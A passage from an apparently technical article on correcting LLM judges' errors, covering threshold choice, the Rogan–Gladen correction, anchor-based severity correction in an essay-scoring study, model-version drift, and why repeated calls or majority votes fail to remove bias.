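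A judge that almost never flags anything is also hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught about a fifth of the faults in automated customer transactions. If the judge reported no faults, the correction had no detections to adjust. When it reported faults in 10% of cases, the true share could have been between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed error rates.

### Correcting the verdicts themselves

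The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the number of faulty passages but doesn't identify them. Even after this correction, only 18% of the sensitive passages that the two-topic judge flags are faulty. A judge's false alarms and misses can also cancel out in the total. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false alarms and 16 misses, but its overall rate was only 4 percentage points too low.

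To correct verdicts, a user needs graded scores and a separate cut-off for each topic. Raising the two-topic judge's cut-off on sensitive topics by 1.5 standard deviations would bring c to +0.5 on both. About 52% of its flags on sensitive passages would then be right, though it would catch 69% of the errors instead of 98%. If the base rate is 10% and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best c is 1.10, so the cut-off on neutral topics should rise too. The user can choose each cut-off by trying several on labelled passages about that topic.

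The closest large test of this kind of recalibration concerns essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. Compared with the human scores, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points too high and the harshest 189 too low. Yet all the judges' correlations with the human scores were between .47 and .56. Severity here resembles a threshold and correlation resembles discrimination, so a judge chosen for its correlation could still be too harsh or too lenient.

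Sunkavalli then corrected each judge by its average error on a set of "anchor" essays that people had scored. The typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A few dozen essays therefore provided most of the possible gain, but the remaining error was large because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better. Letting the correction stretch or shrink the scale reduced the error only to 154.

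The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Correction with 100 anchors cut wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes to 16%, so the total share of wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%.

A correction can also become outdated when the judge model is updated. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score on the same essays by 133 points. Rescoring 20 anchor essays under both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study. The smallest change, a 19-point shift, took about 100 essays to detect. A correction made for one rubric may not work for another rubric. For some judges, replacing five separate scores with one overall score changed severity as much as moving to a different set of essays.

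When a judge gives several scores in one reply, its general impression tends to influence all of them. In Sunkavalli's test, requesting each score in a separate call roughly halved this effect, from a median correlation of .31 to .16, and reduced it in five of the six judges. Requesting harmfulness and accuracy scores separately might therefore make a judgment about harm less likely to affect the accuracy score, though this is only a reasonable guess because the test covered only essay scores.

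### Why repetition doesn't help

Averaging repeated calls removes only the part of the error that changes from call to call. If a judge scores essays 189 points too low on average, the mean of a hundred calls will still be about 189 points too low. In Sunkavalli's study, differences in severity between judges accounted for 17% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated calls for 8%. Nine of the 12 judges met a common standard of reliability after one call, and the other three after two.

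Taking a majority vote over repeated yes-or-no verdicts can make a bias worse, because it makes the judge's usual answer more likely to be the final verdict, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a particular passage in 60% of calls. A majority vote over 11 independent calls flags it 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 calls flags it 98% of the time.

Moving the threshold doesn't help when d′ is near 0, because H and FA are nearly equal at every threshold. If 10% of passages contain errors, about 10% of the flagged passages will too, wherever the threshold is set. With a base rate of 5%, a d′ of 0.2, and misses and false alarms treated as equally bad, the best c is 14.7, which in practice means never flagging anything. If misses were bad enough relative to false alarms, the best c would be just as extreme in the other direction, and the judge should flag everything.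 Either way, the user could make the same decision without reading the judge's verdicts. The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails, because it divides by H − FA, which is close to 0.

A judge with a clearly negative d′ is easier to repair, because reversing its answers makes them informative. Edwards and colleagues note that the correction still works for a test that is positive more often in healthy people than in sick ones. But the user has to know which inputs need the reversal. The news-trained model in *Represented but misread* gave reversed answers only on chat messages, so flipping every answer would have ruined its judgments of newspaper articles.
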